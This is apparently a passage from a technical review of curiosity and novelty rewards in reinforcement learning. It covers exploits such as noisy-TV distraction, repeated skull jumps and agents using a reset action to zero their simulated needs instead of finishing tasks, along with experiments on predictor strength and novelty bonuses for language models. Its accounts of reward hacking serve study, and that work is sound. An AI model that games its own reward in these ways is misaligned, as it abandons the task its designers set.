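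Both buttons give the compressor the same kind of record, a random bit that repeats. If the compressor, its description language and its background knowledge are all fixed before anyone decides which button is informative, a given policy gets the same score whichever button that is. At least one policy with the highest score always presses a particular button first. If the other button is the informative one, this policy is still optimal, even though it never learns the hidden bit.

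Unlike Rayhawk's seed, this example doesn't depend on the agent's limited computing time, because the compressor always finds the shortest description. The result is still narrow, since it shows only that one of the two wirings has at least one bad optimal policy, and other policies may score just as well. It also depends on the compressor not being given the information about which button matters. Information gain passes the same test, giving a reward of 1 bit for the informative button and 0 for the other, but only because the Bayesian learner is given the wiring. Viteri and colleagues leave open what would happen if the compressor were given it too.

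### When more reward means better exploration

They also prove a positive result for information gain. Suppose the sets of possible worlds, actions and observations are all finite, and every world has a positive prior probability. Then whenever one policy is a strictly better explorer than another by the stand-in test, it earns strictly more undiscounted information gain. If some available policy can stand in for all the others, the policies that maximise this reward are exactly those that can do so. The same is true of Brier gain.

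Because the list is finite, a small average error limits the worst-case error. If the least likely world has probability a, a procedure with an average error of ε can't have an error above ε/a in any world. With 16 equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.1% means an error of at most 1.6% in any of them. The alarm machine has infinitely many worlds with ever smaller probabilities, so its average error can vanish while its worst-case error stays at 1/2. Viteri and colleagues extend the result to some infinite lists, but the list must be compact in the mathematical sense and the prior must have finite entropy.

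Discounting can make the agent choose the less informative option even with few worlds. Suppose it can either get three bits now or wait ten steps and get the same three bits plus a fourth. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the four bits are worth about 1.4 bits at the start, so the agent takes the three.

The theorem also does not guarantee complete exploration. In one example there are two hidden bits, and the agent's first action reveals one of its choice and makes the other permanently unavailable, so no policy can learn both. Either choice gains 1 bit, so an agent maximizing information gain has no reason to prefer one over the other, even if only one of the bits would ever be useful.

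### A score for every case

To cover infinite lists of worlds as well, Viteri and colleagues propose scoring a policy directly by the stand-in test:

score = 1 − weighted sum of the errors that remain

The sum runs over an infinite list of alternative policies, each followed for a fixed number of steps. The list can approximate every possible alternative. A strictly better explorer always gets a higher score, regardless of the prior or the number of worlds.

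No algorithm can calculate this score for every policy. Suppose a policy runs a program and reveals a hidden bit only if the program halts. If the program ever halts, the policy gets the same score as one that reveals the bit immediately; otherwise it learns nothing. An algorithm that could tell these scores apart would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

The argument applies equally to undiscounted information gain, which would be 1 bit or 0 depending on whether the program halts. Discounting makes the reward easy to approximate, because a bit that arrives very late adds almost nothing to it, but it also removes the guarantee that better exploration receives more reward. This need not matter in simple cases like this one, where the agent can reveal the bit at once.

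Viteri and colleagues also compared finite versions of these rewards on 22 small classes of four or eight worlds. A planner that knew exactly how each world responded chose a three-step policy for each reward. The test was how well the policy's history could stand in for the hardest of all 32,768 possible four-step plans. Policies chosen to minimise the average stand-in error over three-step plans had a lower error on this test than policies chosen for Brier gain in 18 classes, an equal error in two, and a higher error in two.

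They then fixed six of the three-step policies in each class as references and gave the planner more steps. The table shows the number of classes, out of 22, in which the new policy's history could stand in for all six, within a given error.

| What the policy maximises or minimises | 4 steps, 2% error | 5 steps, 2% error | 5 steps, 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Brier gain | 6 | 10 | 14 |
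| Count bonus | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Average stand-in error | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Worst stand-in error | 4 | 16 | 19 |

Minimising stand-in error was clearly better with five steps but not with four. With five steps, the count bonus did little better than random actions, and at the looser tolerance it did no better. Information gain beat both the count bonus and random actions, though at 5% error it beat random actions by only one class.

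Viteri and colleagues designed these comparisons after looking at the cases, so the results are exploratory. In an earlier test on ten classes, with the measure of success chosen in advance, a version of their score tied with Brier gain in five classes and lost to it in the other five.

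## Exploits in which the agent produces its own surprises

The four displays run by themselves, so the agent's policy only chooses what to watch. In other environments the policy can produce the surprises, as when the agent could change the television's channel. A better predictor can learn to predict more of the agent's observations, but the policy may be able to keep producing new ones.

### Lingering beside hazards

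The distillation agents in Montezuma's Revenge created their own rare events by repeatedly jumping over a skull. Burda and colleagues also saw agents step on and off disappearing bridges, and they saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another Atari game.

Burda and colleagues labelled many of the peaks in the intrinsic reward from one episode. Eight came at narrow escapes from an enemy, four at lost lives and three at difficult obstacles. The largest peak came at the end, when the agent reached a torch for the first time. The smaller peaks came at fairly rare events that the agent had already experienced several times.

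Besides the rarity of such moments, the way Burda and colleagues treat death probably contributes. They let the agent count intrinsic reward from after a "game over", so the only penalty for dying is the time needed to replay familiar rooms. They were concerned that an agent whose future reward dropped to zero at death might become too cautious to try a risky manoeuvre. The same setting also helped exploration, since agents trained with it found more rooms in runs without any task reward.

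Agents rewarded for prediction error do not necessarily seek death. In the earlier study with the television, Burda and colleagues used this reward and removed the signal that a game had ended. Their agents still tended to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start, which they could already predict well.

A stronger predictor should shorten this exploit. Most of the reward for a skull jump comes from the predictor having too little data, so a predictor that learns more from each jump removes that reward sooner. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) counts this fading as a serious drawback of distillation, because the predictor eventually adapts so well that the signal disappears.

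But the policy responds to differences in reward. If the predictor learns everything faster, the agent may still earn more reward near skulls than in empty corridors, and normalizing the reward would restore its overall size. A better policy might help more, because an agent that rarely failed the jump would soon make successful jumps common. Burda and colleagues don't report how the behaviour changed with a stronger predictor or a better policy.

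### A Pong rally that outlasted the emulator

The 2018 study with the television also included a version of Pong in which curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles. The two agents shared the early layers of one network and had separate outputs for their actions. Neither was rewarded for winning, and their rallies grew longer during training.

According to Burda and colleagues, the rallies "eventually get so long that they break our Atari emulator". After a certain number of steps, the emulator began cycling randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions. They say the change of colours crashed the policy, and episode length jumps suddenly at this point in their graph.

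This isn't clear evidence that the agents exploited a fault. The paper doesn't report that they learned to seek the colours, or that their intrinsic reward rose afterwards. They earned reward for rallying, and long rallies triggered the fault. Once the emulator ignored their actions, no policy could have affected the game.

A predictor that forecast the ball better would reduce the reward for long rallies, so the agents might never reach the fault. Because an emulator is a program, the colours may look random but follow a rule that a strong predictor could learn, as on display B. If they are truly random, they are like display C. If an agent could trigger such a fault and then recover from it, a better predictor might make the fault more attractive by comparison, because the normal game would have nothing surprising left.

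### A screen that never repeats

Distillation stops rewarding the agent for watching a random screen once all its pictures are familiar. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) points out that it would still reward watching a television that stepped through an unlimited series of new pictures. Visit counts would too, because the agent would be seeing each picture for the first time. This would happen even if the order of the pictures were completely fixed.

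Three invented screens separate unpredictable pictures from unfamiliar ones:

| Screen | Reward for forecasting error (surprisal) | Reward for distillation error |
|---|---|---|
| Eight pictures in random order | 3 bits per picture, forever | Fades once all eight are familiar |
| A counter showing 1, 2, 3 and so on | Fades if the predictor learns to count | Lasts while new numbers look unfamiliar |
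| An endless series of unrelated photographs | Lasts | Lasts |

A stronger forecaster ends the exploit on the counter, because earlier numbers determine the next one, but it can't end the exploit on the photographs, because the next photograph can't be predicted from earlier ones. A stronger distillation predictor might end both by matching its target's outputs on pictures it has never seen, but it would then also stop rewarding the agent for entering new rooms.

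*Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested an extreme case in which the agent carried the television with it and could watch at any time. Each look produced a new image of white noise. Watching gave the highest intrinsic reward of any situation measured, both for plain distillation and for a version with an added memory that rewards only unusual surprises. The memory reduced the distraction and improved performance by about 25%.

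Designers sometimes want the agent to look for new content. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) describes agents that collect experience from Game Boy games to train world models. A new line of dialogue changes only a small part of the screen, so a reward for new images largely misses it. The designers therefore added a reward for new text, which encourages the agent to start conversations and open menus. They also stopped rewarding anything that an agent had found in an earlier round. A game with a fixed script eventually runs out of new lines, but an agent that could type its own text on the screen could keep producing them.

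### Resetting the source of reward

An agent may also be able to change the quantities from which its reward is calculated. Two studies from November 2026 tested this with agents rewarded for relieving simulated needs, much as eating relieves hunger. One of the needs is for new views, but the rewards use no predictor and are not novelty signals.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, used small grid worlds in which the agent has to find a key and open a door. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The reward is

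reward = sum of squared needs before the step − sum of squared needs after it

The sum starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't fall below zero. The intermediate values cancel when the rewards from an episode are added up, so their total can't exceed 0.75 whatever the agent does. Completing the task gives a further reward of up to 1. Metoyer then gave the agent an extra action that set all three needs to zero.

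In the first grid world, agents trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second grid world, they learned it in all 20 runs without the reset and in none of the 20 with it. Completing the task was still the better choice. On 200 sampled layouts of each world, Metoyer found routes that used the reset once or twice, finished the task and earned at least 1.46, about twice what an agent could get without finishing.

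The agents' actions stayed close to random, and in some settings they pressed reset less often than a random policy would. They still collected 93–96% of the maximum reward from their needs. Metoyer's untested explanation is that a nearly random policy already gets most of this reward, and that the frequent relief masks the rare reward for reaching the goal.

A large enough penalty for each reset restored success at the task. All 20 runs succeeded with a penalty of 0.1 or 1 per press, but only 3 of 20 did with a penalty of 0.01. Agents trained on the task reward alone succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, so an intrinsic reward that the agent could reset for a penalty of 0.01 was worse than no intrinsic reward.

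Even without the reset, some agents learned to produce rewarded events. When needs grew quickly in the first grid world, up to 18 of 20 runs ended with agents that kept picking up the key or opening and closing the door, which earned them less than finishing the task would have. In the second world, agents repeated such actions early in training, but almost all of them stopped.

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), Metoyer used an automatic search to choose a reward. Over 1,560 training runs, the search varied twelve numbers that set how strongly four events (a new view, a pickup, a drop, and opening or closing a door) affect the agent's needs. On a task the search had not used, the success rate averaged over training was 0.457 with the selected reward, 0.064 with a simple novelty bonus, and 0.004 with the task reward alone.

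Metoyer then retrained agents with the selected reward and a free reset action. The search hadn't included this action, so it couldn't have rejected rewards that are vulnerable to a reset. The agents' average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that other agents reached with the task reward alone, and the number of successful runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20.

Both studies use simple grid worlds and one learning algorithm, and neither tests a novelty reward whose memory the agent can erase. A calculation suggests that a stronger predictor would help little if an agent rewarded for raw prediction error could watch display B and wipe its predictor's memory. If the agent earns 8 bits per look until the predictor learns the rule after 128 looks, then spends one step wiping the memory and starts again, it averages about 7.9 bits per step. With a predictor that needed only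 10 looks, it would still average about 7.3 bits.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Instead of improving the predictor, a designer can change how the bonus adds up. Potential-based correction starts by giving every state a number, its potential, which says how desirable it is to be there. The agent then receives

bonus = γ × potential of the new state − potential of the old state

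where γ is the discount factor. Suppose watching a television has a potential of 8, everything else has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.99. Starting to watch earns 7.92, each further step of watching costs 0.08, and leaving costs 8. After discounting, these add up to zero whether the agent leaves after one step, after a hundred or never. The bonus can guide the agent early in training, but it can't make watching part of the best policy.

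Curiosity rewards depend on what the agent has already seen, so a potential based only on its current state isn't enough. Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on the agent's whole history. For ordinary training, they prove that the correction works if the potential has an upper limit and never falls. Over an episode, the bonuses cancel except for the potential at the start and end. A potential that only rises towards a limit must eventually almost stop changing, after which it can give one policy only a tiny advantage over another.

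Prediction error doesn't meet this condition, because it rises when the agent watches static and falls when the agent looks away. Lidayan and colleagues suggest replacing it with two potentials. One is a fixed model's error on the current state, which draws the agent towards unfamiliar places. The other is the best accuracy the predictor has reached so far on a fixed set of test cases. Watching static can't keep raising that accuracy. The guarantee holds whether the predictor is strong or weak.

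They tested a similar potential on MountainCar, in which a car must build up speed by first climbing the opposite slope. When they rewarded the agent directly for its distance from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. When they instead used the greatest distance reached so far as the potential, it learned to reach the goal sooner than without a bonus.

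With the correction and no task reward, every policy earns the same total, so the bonus gives the agent no lasting reason to prefer one policy to another. The correction also guarantees only that the best policy stays the best, and training may not find that policy. Metoyer's rewards cancel in nearly the same way, and finishing the task was still the best choice in the first study, but the agents failed to learn to do it.

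In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) tested a related correction, generalized reward matching, which adds the intrinsic reward and then subtracts it later in the episode, adjusted for discounting. They applied it to three bonuses in simple grid worlds, with ten runs for each combination, and compared where the agents spent their time with where an agent without a bonus did. In the table, 0 means the same pattern and 2 means no overlap. Each cell gives the difference without the correction, then with it.

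| Bonus | Key and door | Empty room | Four rooms | Two doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely seen observations | 0.40, 0.37 | 0.42, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.72 | 0.50, 0.61 |
| Random actions | 0.43, 0.48 | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.84, 0.67 | 0.99, 0.55 |
| Prediction error | 0.31, 0.49 | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.63 |

The correction brought the agents closer to the comparison agent in only five of the twelve cases. Its effect on task success was also mixed. In a larger key-and-door world that agents never learned without a bonus, agents with the bonus for rare observations succeeded in four of ten runs, and those with the corrected version succeeded in six. In the world with two doors, agents with the same bonus succeeded in all ten runs, and those with the corrected version succeeded in seven. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues point out that training may end long before agents reach the best policy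 the theory describes. These worlds contained no television or reset action, so the study doesn't show how well the correction removes exploits that use them.

### When odd behaviour is useful

A large difference in that table isn't necessarily bad, because the agents without a bonus often hadn't learned the best route. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found that bonuses sometimes moved agents closer to it. But in the four-room world, most of the bonuses seemed to distract agents from the goal.

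Burda and colleagues likewise count long Pong rallies among the useful behaviours curiosity produced. Across 48 Atari games, agents rewarded only for errors in predicting inverse-dynamics features outscored random agents in 75% of them. They suggest that game designers tend to place new things along the path to success. An agent that practises jumping over a skull may be learning a skill it needs in later rooms.

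Lidayan and colleagues offer a way to tell useful exploration from an exploit. For an ideal learner in a given situation, they define

value of information = expected task reward with what the agent has learned − expected task reward with only its initial beliefs

Searching an empty part of a maze has value by this measure because it leaves less of the maze to search, but watching static has none. The measure requires a task, or at least a range of tasks the agent might face, and calculating it exactly is rarely feasible.

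One practical test would be to train two copies of the agent's predictor, one on recordings of the suspicious behaviour and one on the same amount of other experience. If the first copy predicts no better than the second in other situations, the behaviour is probably an exploit. For jumping over the skull, a designer could also check whether practice helps the agent get past hazards in other rooms. Both tests should use recent recordings, because early jumps may teach the agent something that later ones don't. Burda and colleagues only describe the agents' behaviour, so we don't know whether the jumping was useful.

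### Ignorance, randomness and control

Whether a better predictor ends these behaviours depends on what keeps the reward coming:

| Behaviour | What keeps the reward coming | Effect of a better predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping over skulls | Ignorance: hazards stay rare in the data | The reward fades sooner, but another rare event may replace it |
| Long Pong rallies | Ignorance of how the rally will continue | The reward fades as the forecasts improve |
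| Changing to a random channel | Randomness that the agent can call up | None on the part of the reward that comes from noise |
| Stepping through endless new pictures | Control over the supply of new input | Ends it only if the predictor can generalise to the new pictures |
| Resetting simulated needs | Control over the numbers behind the reward | None, because the reward has no predictor |

Putting off a look at display D's seed also relies on control, in that case over the order in which the agent sees things.

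## Experiments that change the predictor's strength or speed

Most of the argument about stronger predictors so far rests on proofs and worked examples. Several experiments are also relevant, though nearly all were designed to answer a different question. They vary different kinds of predictor strength, and learning speed is the easiest of these to reason about.

### A reward that runs out before the policy arrives

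Suppose a newly opened room gives an intrinsic reward of 1, and this reward halves every 50 visits as the predictor learns what the room looks like. At first the agent gets there only by chance, and the policy needs 200 visits to learn the route. By then the reward has halved four times, to 1/16.

In the table, the policy stays the same while the predictor's speed varies. The last column is the total reward the agent could still collect from the room after learning the route.

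| Reward halves every | Reward left after 200 visits | Total still to collect |
|---|---|---|
| 25 visits | 1/256 | 0.14 |
| 50 visits | 1/16 | 4.5 |
| 100 visits | 1/4 | 36 |
| 200 visits | 1/2 | 145 |

If the predictor learns half as fast, so that the reward halves every 100 visits instead of every 50, about eight times as much is left to collect. A faster policy would also leave more reward to collect. If it needed only 100 visits to learn the exploit, a quarter of the reward would remain at that point instead of a sixteenth.

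Noise makes a fast predictor more of a problem when the reward is raw prediction error. Suppose the agent can also watch coin flips that give a steady reward of 0.1. If the room's reward halves every 50 visits, it falls below 0.1 after about 166 visits, before the policy has learned the route. If it halves every 100 visits, this takes about 332 visits, so the room still gives the trained policy more reward than the coin flips for some 130 visits. A faster predictor can therefore send the agent to the coin flips sooner without making them any more rewarding.

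### Holding the predictor back

In their distillation experiments, Burda and colleagues expected that running more copies of a game in parallel would help the policy catch short-lived rewards, as long as the extra data didn't also make the predictor learn faster. They therefore dropped observations at random from the predictor's training data, keeping a quarter of them with 128 copies of the game, an eighth with 256, and one in 32 with 1,024.

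Each round of training covers 128 steps in every copy. With 32 copies, both networks train on 4,096 observations per round. With 1,024 copies, the policy trains on 131,072 and the predictor still trains on about 4,096. The experiment therefore changes how fast the policy learns while keeping the predictor's learning speed roughly constant. The paper's default is 128 copies, so the standard distillation agent's predictor trains on only a quarter of the policy's data.

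In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with a recurrent policy (one that keeps a memory between steps) reached a mean score of 7,570 with 32 copies and 10,070 with 1,024, but the larger setup had also processed about ten times as many frames. One run with 32 copies visited all 24 rooms of the first level and reached 17,500 in its best game, while one run with 1,024 copies had a mean score of 14,415. Results in this game vary a lot between runs. Burda and colleagues suggest that early choices, such as going left or right from the first room, have a large effect.

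The higher mean fits the idea that a policy needs to keep up with its predictor, but more data per update can improve a policy for other reasons. The paper reports no run with more than 32 copies in which the predictor trained on all the data, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from training the predictor on only part of the data.

Davoodabadi, Hashemi Dijujin and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *PreND*, observed that the distillation reward dropped after very few training iterations. Rewards were then similar everywhere, which gave the agent little reason to prefer one state over another. To slow the predictor, they multiplied its learning rate by 0.01 and left the policy's unchanged. The agent with the slower predictor scored better than the ordinary one in the Atari games Boxing and Riverraid.

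The study also tried to slow the predictor's learning by removing layers and by applying spectral normalization, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input. Neither helped, although lowering the learning rate did. The evidence is thin because it comes from one study, whose main comparison used two games with two runs each.

A third agent did best. Its predictor and target network both worked on features from a large image network pretrained on several Atari games. This gives the predictor more prior knowledge, but it also changes the target the predictor has to copy, so the result can't be attributed to that knowledge alone.

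Slowing the predictor can also prolong rewards for distractions. If a reward's half-life grew in proportion to the slowdown, a learning rate 100 times lower would lengthen it from 50 visits to 5,000. The agent would then reach the new room with 97% of the reward left, but it would also still get nearly the full reward for jumping over a skull or looking at new pictures on a television. This problem was unlikely to show up in these games because neither had an added source of noise that could have trapped the agent.

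### Twenty-four rewards on shared world models

A predictor can also be stronger because it describes the environment better. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, ran the broadest comparison of this kind, with 24 intrinsic rewards and three types of world model. All the agents are versions of DreamerV3, which trains its policy on imagined sequences, much as Plan2Explore does. The world models differ in what they learn to produce:

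- The standard DreamerV3 model reconstructs the current image or sensor reading.
- NE-Dreamer predicts a compressed version of the next observation.
- R2-Dreamer matches a compressed version of the current one.

Each intrinsic reward is calculated from the world model's internal state, but training the reward's own networks doesn't change the world model. A reward can therefore improve the world model only by leading the agent to collect more useful data.

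After exploring without a task, an agent keeps its world model and recorded experience but gets a new, untrained policy for the task. Keller and colleagues then let it practise and compare its score with that of an agent trained from scratch with the same amount of practice. They express the difference as a percentage of the score reached by full training on the task. The table gives averages over nine settings, which pair each of the three world models with each of three environments: a simulated walking robot with body sensors, the same robot with a camera, and the game Craftax.

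| Intrinsic reward | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Prediction error in the world model's own features | 17.7% |
| Prediction error in inverse-dynamics features | 12.8% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 19.8% |
| Distillation | 20.1% |
| Never Give Up (distillation combined with novelty within the episode) | 23.8% |

Plain prediction error performed nearly as well as disagreement and distillation. Two ensemble-based rewards that were more elaborate did worse than simple disagreement, with gains of 18.0% and 10.7%. Keller and colleagues conclude that a good world model can supply much of the structure that exploration needs, so combining it with a simple reward may be enough.

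This doesn't mean that a good world model makes prediction error safe, because the study describes no television, random pixels or other deliberately added noise. Surprisal also worked well in Mastermind until the game included noise. Disagreement should have its largest advantage over prediction error where there is something unpredictable to watch. Likewise, with no added noise to filter out, inverse-dynamics features may have hurt performance more than they helped. The rewards differ in other details too, so the table can't prove this explanation.

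In Craftax, the agent gathers materials and makes tools, and many achievements require earlier ones. Plain prediction error did well there when agents had no task practice, although even the best reward reached only 51% of the score from full task training. After 500,000 steps of practice, the agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. An agent without exploration needed about 3.1 million steps to match it. This comparison leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration, so exploring first saves resources only if the same world model serves several tasks or if exploring takes fewer resources than practising the task.

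In another test, Keller and colleagues kept the world model fixed and varied how many updates the task policy received in imagination before practising in the real environment. For the walking robot with a camera, more updates improved performance both before and after practice. In Craftax, going from 5,000 updates to 50,000 improved the initial score but made later learning worse. Going to 500,000 did not improve the initial score further and made later learning much worse.

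They suggest that the world model predicts familiar situations accurately but represents the steps needed for further progress poorly, and that the policy then commits to what works inside the model. Here the policy keeps improving against a predictor that has stopped learning, which is the opposite of a predictor outgrowing its policy. The experiment also uses imagined task rewards, not curiosity rewards. The last comparison is harder to interpret because the policies with 500,000 updates came from the exploration phase, when the world model was still changing, while the others started afresh on a frozen model.

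The study can't isolate the effect of the world model's size either, because size changed only when the task did. The model had about 12 million parameters for the walking robot and about 200 million for Craftax.

### Driving in an unfamiliar town

*InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) kept the world model's design constant and changed only the reward. Its agents also used DreamerV3 and drove for 500,000 steps in one simulated town with no task reward. Khanzada and Kwon then froze the agents completely and tested them on four routes in each of two towns. A run succeeded only if the car finished the route without colliding, violating a lane rule, leaving the road or driving in the wrong direction.

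The table gives success rates. The last two columns give the rates in the new town after 10,000 more steps of practice in the first town, either on following a lane or on avoiding collisions.

| Reward while exploring | First town | New town | New town, lane practice | New town, collision practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 75.7% | 73.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Distillation | 68.6% | 55.8% | 95.0% | 88.8% |
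| Prediction error | 62.6% | 48.6% | 79.6% | 85.0% |

Disagreement had a much larger advantage here than in the study by Keller and colleagues. Traffic may be one reason, because the other cars drove on autopilot from varying starting conditions and a forward-facing camera could not show everything they would do next. An agent rewarded for prediction error might have spent its time near cars whose moves it couldn't predict. But Khanzada and Kwon didn't measure where the agents went while exploring, and after lane practice, distillation did slightly better than disagreement. The agents also saw a simplified image that labeled each pixel as road, car and so on, which removed visual noise such as flickering leaves.

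### From a table of counts to a learned world model

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) deliberately included randomness in the grid world they used in *From Curiosity to Competence*. Ice makes the agent slip in random directions, and lava ends the episode. They tested an agent that stores its model as a table of counts and a Dreamer agent that learns its own description of the world from images.

With information gain as the reward, the table-based agent explored more thoroughly than with any other reward, but it also kept returning to the ice to learn the random movements there, and often slid into the lava. Information gain measures how much one more observation is expected to change the prediction. After n flips of a fair coin, another flip changes the estimated probability of heads by about 1/(2n). The reward on ice fades in a similar way, but more slowly than on solid ground, where one observation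 is almost enough to learn what a move does.

The Dreamer agent had the more capable predictor, but it was also drawn to noise. In a version of the environment with randomly moving walls and no lava, the agent rewarded for information gain saw many different images but seldom reached the goal. Mantiuk and colleagues found that it fixated on the unpredictable movements and conclude that, in practice, information gain often fails to separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty.

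The formula offers a more specific explanation. Calculating the expected shift was too expensive for the Dreamer agent, so Mantiuk and colleagues used a substitute:

reward = divergence of the state inferred after seeing the observation from the state predicted before it

This divergence compares two beliefs about the current state of the world, not about how the world works. If the inferred state records the symbol on display C exactly and the prediction gives each symbol a probability of 1/256, the divergence is 8 bits at every look, which equals the surprisal. The stronger predictor therefore came with a reward that doesn't fade on noise, so the failure is weak evidence about true information gain.

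The learned model also created an exploit that the table didn't have. For a novelty reward, both agents counted how often they had met each state. The Dreamer agent's states are its own internal codes, and parts of these codes kept changing during training, so familiar places could look new. The novelty agent earned reward this way, and its observations and actions were the least varied of all the Dreamer agents tested. A fixed table always gives the same place the same label, which prevents this exploit.

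The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the predictor's strength, because the two agents also differed in their policies, inputs and training length. It does show that replacing a simple predictor with a more flexible one can introduce a new source of unearned reward.

### A predictor that remembers the building

*Remember to be Curious* (2026) comes closer to changing the predictor alone. Its agent explores photorealistic 3D scans of indoor scenes in which nothing moves. At each step it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or pause. The predictor builds a 3D reconstruction of the scene during the episode and uses it to render what the agent should see next. If the actual image differs enough from the rendered one, the agent gets a reward.

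During training, this predictor receives the camera's exact position and a depth image, while the policy sees only colour images. The reward calculation blurs and shrinks both images before comparing them, so that errors in fine texture don't earn reward, and it ignores any difference below a threshold.

They then varied the predictor's memory. With the full reconstruction, the agent sought out doorways, went down corridors and returned to junctions it had passed. With a reconstruction from only the last 64 frames, it roamed locally. With Pathak and colleagues' inverse-dynamics method, which keeps no lasting record of the scene, agents spun in place or got stuck against walls.

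The 64-frame result is consistent with how long each behavior takes. A full turn takes 24 steps, so a 64-frame memory still covers the whole view when the agent completes the turn, and spinning soon stops giving reward. But a walk through a few nearby rooms can take more than 64 steps. In that case, the predictor has forgotten the first room by the time the agent returns, and seeing it again earns new reward. This is the exploit by forgetting and relearning, which until now had been supported only by argument.

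Here, a stronger predictor did end an exploit, and the agent turned to places it hadn't seen. The strength that mattered was memory, which a large network doesn't necessarily provide. In the designers' example, a large video model generates an entirely different scene after the camera turns 360 degrees on the spot.

They also weakened the policy while keeping the full reconstruction. Policies that could see only the last 1, 4 or 16 frames explored less than one with a long memory. The predictor no longer rewarded familiar rooms, but these policies couldn't remember which way led to unfamiliar ones. When the predictor is much stronger than the policy, closing an exploit may therefore leave the agent wandering with little reward.

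With both memories, the agent saw 74.9% of the reachable surfaces in new scenes within 1,024 steps, slightly more than the best competing method (74.6%), which also had a depth camera. But the scenes contained no televisions or moving objects. A reconstruction of a static scene can't predict what a television will show or how an object will move, so a screen of random noise might still trap this agent.

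### The missing experiment

A direct test of this report's question would vary the predictor's size, hold the policy fixed and include a stochastic trap. No published study appears to do all three. The table compares the closest experiments.

| Study | What changes in the predictor | Same policy design throughout? | Deliberate randomness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burda and colleagues, parallel games | Speed relative to the policy | Yes, but with more data | Sticky actions |
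| Davoodabadi and colleagues | Speed, number of layers, prior knowledge | Yes | None added |
| Keller and colleagues | Type of world model | Yes | None described |
| Mantiuk and colleagues | Table or learned model | No | Ice, moving walls |
| *Remember to be Curious* | Memory | Yes | None |
| Bhaskara and Wang | Nothing, only the reward changes | Yes | Random pixels |

Other work varies the predictor's network but leaves out the agent's choice of what to observe. *Toward Explainable Offline RL* (Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri, 2025) compares distillation predictors with 1, 3 and 10 layers. Its agents learned from fixed recordings, with the distillation error as an extra training loss and not as a reward for exploring, so they could not seek out noise. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' measurements of ensemble disagreement cover a far wider range of sizes but involve no policy. *CURIO* (2026), which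 adds a curiosity reward to a language model's search for solutions to mathematical problems, compares three types of predictor network but doesn't present this as a test of size.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) varies predictor size from 3.75 million to 305.5 million parameters, though the step up from the smallest model also added training data. The larger predictors forecast better, but their plannable range, which measures how far ahead a model can guide the choice of actions, stayed at ten. The study concerns planning towards a goal, so it has no curiosity reward to exploit, but it gives a reason not to assume that better forecasts always change what an agent does.

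Bhaskara and Wang's grid would be a convenient place to run the missing experiment, since it is small and their code is public. As it stands, though, it could show little about the effect of predictor size. The patterns in neighbouring learnable cells are shifted copies of one another, which makes them easy to learn, and no predictor can learn the coin flips in the other half. The grid would need a third region, with a rule like display B's that only the larger predictors could master. The experimenters could then train the same policy with each predictor and record where it spent its time. With raw prediction error as the reward, some agents trained with the weak predictor should stay in the third region. Agents trained with the strong one should leave it, and the record would show whether they went to the learnable cells or to the coin flips.

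### Reward models of different sizes

The nearest measured analogy comes from reward models, networks trained to score a language model's answers as people would. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models of many sizes on the judgements of a larger judge model, used in place of people, and then optimised a policy of fixed size against each. The reward model's score kept rising, but the judge model's score rose and then fell as the policy began to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Larger reward models allowed more real improvement before the fall. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh judgements tended to reduce the problem, with smaller gains each time. Both results suggest that a stronger source of reward is harder to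 exploit, but they may not carry over to curiosity. A reward model's output is supposed to match a fixed standard, so making it more accurate brings the reward closer to what the designer wants. When the curiosity reward is prediction error, it measures the predictor's mistakes, and greater accuracy doesn't remove the ones caused by noise.

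## Novelty rewards in the training of language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by sampling from its own predictions, so the same network is both predictor and policy. In a game, a designer can pair a small policy with a large predictor, but in language model training the policy is usually the largest network, and the novelty score often comes from the policy itself or from a much smaller separate network.

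Most of this work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of solutions to a maths problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that solution. Such training tends to narrow a model to a few ways of solving problems, and researchers add novelty bonuses to counteract this.

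As Yang, Jiang and colleagues note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the next state is just the text so far plus the chosen token, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The environment has no equivalent of the noisy television, but the model can produce its own noise by writing improbable text.

### A bonus for improbable answers

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, first tried counting how often the model had produced similar solutions. This failed because most solutions fell into the same few categories. They then turned to the model's own probabilities:

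1. The model writes a group of solutions, and the checker gives each a reward r.
2. The surprise bonus B is the average surprisal of a solution's tokens under the model that wrote it.
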